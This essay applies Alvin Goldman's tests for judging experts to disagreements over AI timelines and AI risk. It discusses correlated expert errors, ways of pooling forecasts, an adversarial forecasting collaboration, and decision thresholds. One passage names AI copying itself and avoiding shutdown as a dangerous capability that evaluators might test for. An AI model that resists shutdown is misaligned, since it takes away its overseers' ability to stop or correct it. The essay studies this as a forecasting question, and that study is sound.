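Most people can't rerun METR's tests or judge a technical argument about neural networks, so they have to decide which experts to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks whether they can do this rationally or only by blind trust. It lists five kinds of evidence an outsider can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their past record. All five are available for AI timelines, but most help less than they would in choosing between two doctors.

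### Applying Goldman's tests to AI timelines

Outsiders often can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something from how a debate goes. If Alice answers all of Bob's objections and Bob never answers hers, Alice probably knows more, even if outsiders can't judge the answers. Quick, polished answers are poor evidence of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

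Neither camp has won the timelines debate in this way. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, mostly just gave different odds of an intelligence explosion.

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, but prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Kokotajlo's dates seem to him to depend on a multi-step argument for why a shortage of computing power won't slow the search for better methods, and he can't fully follow it. He also agrees with Lifland more when they talk. Being unable to follow an argument is a fair reason to give it less weight, but agreement in conversation may only mean that two people share assumptions. Alexander himself puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027 and 75% by 2045. He leaves some probability for later dates partly because intelligent people such as Narayanan and Kapoor take them seriously.

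Third-party appraisals of experts do little to help a non-expert choose between them. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because examiners give it to people who accept what the examiners consider basic. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, so the award doesn't help a reader choose between them, and no institution certifies people as forecasters of AGI. The closest credential is the title of superforecaster, which people earned by forecasting over much shorter periods.

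Comparing experts' motives is most useful when only one side has something to gain. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pick promising drugs to study. In the AI dispute, laboratory staff, forecasters and critics all have something to gain, so comparing their motives will mostly lead an outsider to trust each of them a little less.

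Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence, because non-experts can check predictions they could never have made themselves. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Few people today can work out whether it is true, but anyone in the city that day can check by looking up. A correct prediction is also less likely to be luck when there were many possible answers. By that standard, a forecaster deserves more credit for predicting a benchmark score closely than for saying that AGI won't arrive this year. But accuracy on benchmarks has not yet distinguished people with short timelines from people with long ones, and nobody can check a forecast of AGI in time to use the result.

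*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls for giving up Goldman's problem. It notes that his followers try to assess the experts because assessing the issue directly looks extremely unpromising, given how much training the experts have. Direct assessment is somewhat more promising for AI timelines. Nobody has practice at forecasting AGI, so an outsider who asks whether each step of a forecast is plausible is more likely to be right than one who second-guesses a surgeon.

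### Why a hundred experts can count as two

The remaining kind of evidence is agreement, which people often measure by counting the experts on each side. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as accurate as the guru, but an outsider who has heard him learns nothing more from hearing them.

When one expert agrees with another, the agreement adds evidence only if the second expert can catch some of the first one's mistakes. The two don't have to work independently. Suppose a researcher predicts AGI by 2031, and an outsider gives her prediction a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning she is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. If a colleague adopts her view 80% of the time whether or not it is true, his agreement has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the total stays at 3. If he instead checks her reasons, and would agree 80%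 of the time when she is right but only 40% when she is wrong, his ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2, and the total is 3 × 2 = 6.

The same problem affects averages. Suppose that n experts make errors of the same typical size, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has a variance of s², the average of n unrelated errors has a variance of s²/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)r, because each error now tends to move with the other n − 1. The average is therefore only as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

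effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two. The last row of this table uses the number of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI survey.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Each expert's error is partly personal and partly shared with the others. Averaging their forecasts cancels the personal parts but leaves the shared part, however many experts there are. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are therefore more informative than 2,778 whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do, so he likewise argues that creationists would not deserve more trust even if they outnumbered the scientists.

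Nobody can measure r for AGI dates until AGI arrives. It could be high even though researchers' dates are decades apart, because an error that moves everyone's date by ten years leaves the gaps between the dates unchanged. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. Many researchers who expect AGI soon also rely on the same measurements from METR, and many who expect it later rely on the same precedent, the slow spread of electricity and computers.

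Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and think the case for earlier dates is stronger because all three have moved toward earlier dates. The methods are probably less independent than this suggests, because survey respondents and traders can read about the models, and they all saw the release of ChatGPT.

### Combining 60% and 10%

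Suppose an outsider trusts two experts equally. One gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other 10%. The simplest way to combine their forecasts is to average them, which gives 35%.

Another common method is to average the log-odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 60% means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and 10% means odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.11. For two experts, averaging the logarithms and converting back is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

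√(1.5 × 0.11) ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 correspond to a probability of 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or about 29%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average. In its example, one expert says 10% and another says 1%, so the simple average is 5.5%, while the log-odds method gives 3.2%. The simple average makes most sense if one expert has the right picture of AI, the other has the wrong one, and the outsider can't tell which. It also limits the influence of a single overconfident person. If the sceptic in the first example had said one in a million instead of 10%, the simple average would have fallen only from 35% to 30%, but the log-odds method would have given 0.12%.

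Averaging log-odds makes more sense if each expert knows something the other doesn't, so that both forecasts are evidence. It also handles news consistently. Suppose a company releases a new model, and both experts agree that it doubles the odds. Their forecasts rise from 60% and 10% to 75% and 18%. With log-odds, the outsider gets 45% whether she combines the forecasts before or after the news. With simple averaging, she gets 52% if she averages first and then doubles the odds, but 47% if she averages after the experts update, although the information is the same.

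The two methods' results differ by only six percentage points, while the experts' estimates differ by 50. Neither method gives any reason to think the truth lies between those estimates. If the experts disagree because one expects AI research to compound and the other doesn't, learning which of them is right should move the outsider well away from 35%, towards that expert's estimate.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discusses ways to express a probability without hiding what you don't know. Imagine a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you know nothing about. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. An outsider could similarly say that the chance of transformative AI by 2030 is between 10% and 60%. This range shows the outsider's uncertainty better than a single figure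 of 35% would, but it doesn't help someone choose between two policies if one is better below 30% and the other is better above it.

### Should equals meet in the middle?

Philosophers have a related dispute about what two equally capable people should do when they disagree. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen and Adam Elga think each should move towards the other's answer, because each has as much reason to think she made a mistake as to think her friend did. Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts after people disagree about it. If one friend calculated correctly and the other slipped, the first has better support for her answer and doesn't need to move as far.

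An outsider can't easily follow Kelly's advice, because she would already have to know who had read the evidence correctly. Moving to the middle is easier, but that advice applies only to disagreements between equals. Elga himself thinks opponents in a large dispute, such as the one over abortion, often won't consider each other equals, because they also disagree about many related questions.

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 will probably think LeCun is wrong about what LLMs can learn and how much test results mean, as well as about the date. LeCun can say the same about them. Each side can therefore dismiss the other by pointing to mistakes that are themselves in dispute. An outsider should count only the mistakes she can check, such as LeCun's failed example of the object on the table. Laboratory staff may be better at forecasting the next few months. But no checkable evidence gives either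 side a clear advantage in predicting when transformative AI will arrive, so it is reasonable to treat them roughly as equals on that question.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people can't go on disagreeing if they are perfectly rational, start from the same probabilities, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current forecasts. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that real people may well start from different probabilities, and that it is hard to make their honest forecasts common knowledge. Kokotajlo and Erdil have heard each other's numbers and still disagree, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail for them.

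### An eight-week argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied this kind of persistent disagreement in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views. The subject was the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100, not the date of AGI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in 2024. The "concerned" group was 11 domain experts, and the "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

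For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but their forecasts hardly changed. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The fall to 20% was not all due to persuasion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

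Few people had changed their minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament either. One participant, commenting on the Institute's announcement, doubted that written threads suited such complex topics and said he had wanted to set up calls. The later project had calls, so the written format probably wasn't the main obstacle.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if the answer was no, and the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theories, would worry more if it was yes. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage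 points by only about 1.2 points.

A crux can matter a lot to one person and still have a small average effect. In one illustration, someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 25%, because if she expected the answer to lower her estimate on balance, she should have lowered it already.

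The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Economic effects and many gains in capability would have changed few minds in either group. But both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have new information, but it can also lead people in the same group to make the same mistakes.

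Scientists in other adversarial collaborations report more changes of belief. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of them could run joint studies to find out when each side's theory held, which nobody can do for the date of AGI.

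When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about dates, both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A reader objected that the displacement question didn't make clear whether people who defer to trustworthy AI advisers count as displaced, so some of the 405-year gap may come from the wording.

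The two groups based their forecasts on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. These differences probably also affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so the camps may not move much closer even if they understand each other better.

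The weakness of the near-term cruxes is less likely to carry over to forecasts of arrival dates, because these get tested sooner than forecasts about 2100. If there is no intelligence explosion before 2029, for example, the result will favour Erdil's forecast of about 20% over Kokotajlo's of more than 50% by at least 1.6 to one (80% to 50%). The project also can't show how stubborn AI researchers in general would be, because it had only 22 participants and the concerned ones came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

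### Acting on a 20% or a 50% chance

People who disagree about dates can still agree about what to do. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives within a few years, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival that soon is more than 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, so people who put the chance at 20% and people who put it at 50% should both support it. If it cost $7 billion, the threshold would be 35%, and the two groups should disagree about whether to buy it. For the outsider whose experts give 60% and 10%, the choice of pooling method would matter only if the threshold fell between the two pooled estimates, 29% and 35%.

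The estimate of how much damage an action would prevent may be less certain than the forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that officials can tell little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a particular action would change the outcome. They recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including government staff who can evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. For dangerous capabilities, they would plan around the shorter plausible timelines, since building testing capacity too early does less harm than building it too late.

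They also warn that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Rules that come too early can favour large companies over startups, which find it harder to pay for compliance. Such rules can also discourage useful research, and nobody can measure how many discoveries are lost as a result.

The difference between a 20% and a 50% chance of transformative AI in the next few years matters most when preparing for one outcome means giving up something in the other. For example, suppose a research funder has to choose between a two-year project worth 1 unit and an eight-year project worth 1.5 units. The longer project will be worthless if transformative AI arrives that soon. At 20%, its expected value is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so it is the better choice. At 50%, its expected value is only 0.75, so the shorter project is better. A student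 deciding between a six-year doctorate and an immediate job in AI policy faces a similar choice.

Strict limits on training new models are also much easier to justify at 50%, because their drawbacks begin immediately and their main benefit depends on dangerous AI being near. A government that thinks 20% is right might wait for signs of unemployment before paying for large retraining schemes. Waiting is riskier at 50%, because such schemes take years to set up.

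For choices like these, Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which evidence would change the plan. Their examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Recent models can finish some tasks that take people about a working week, so the first of these may be close. But if progress accelerates sharply inside a laboratory, outsiders may not see these signs until they have little time left to act.
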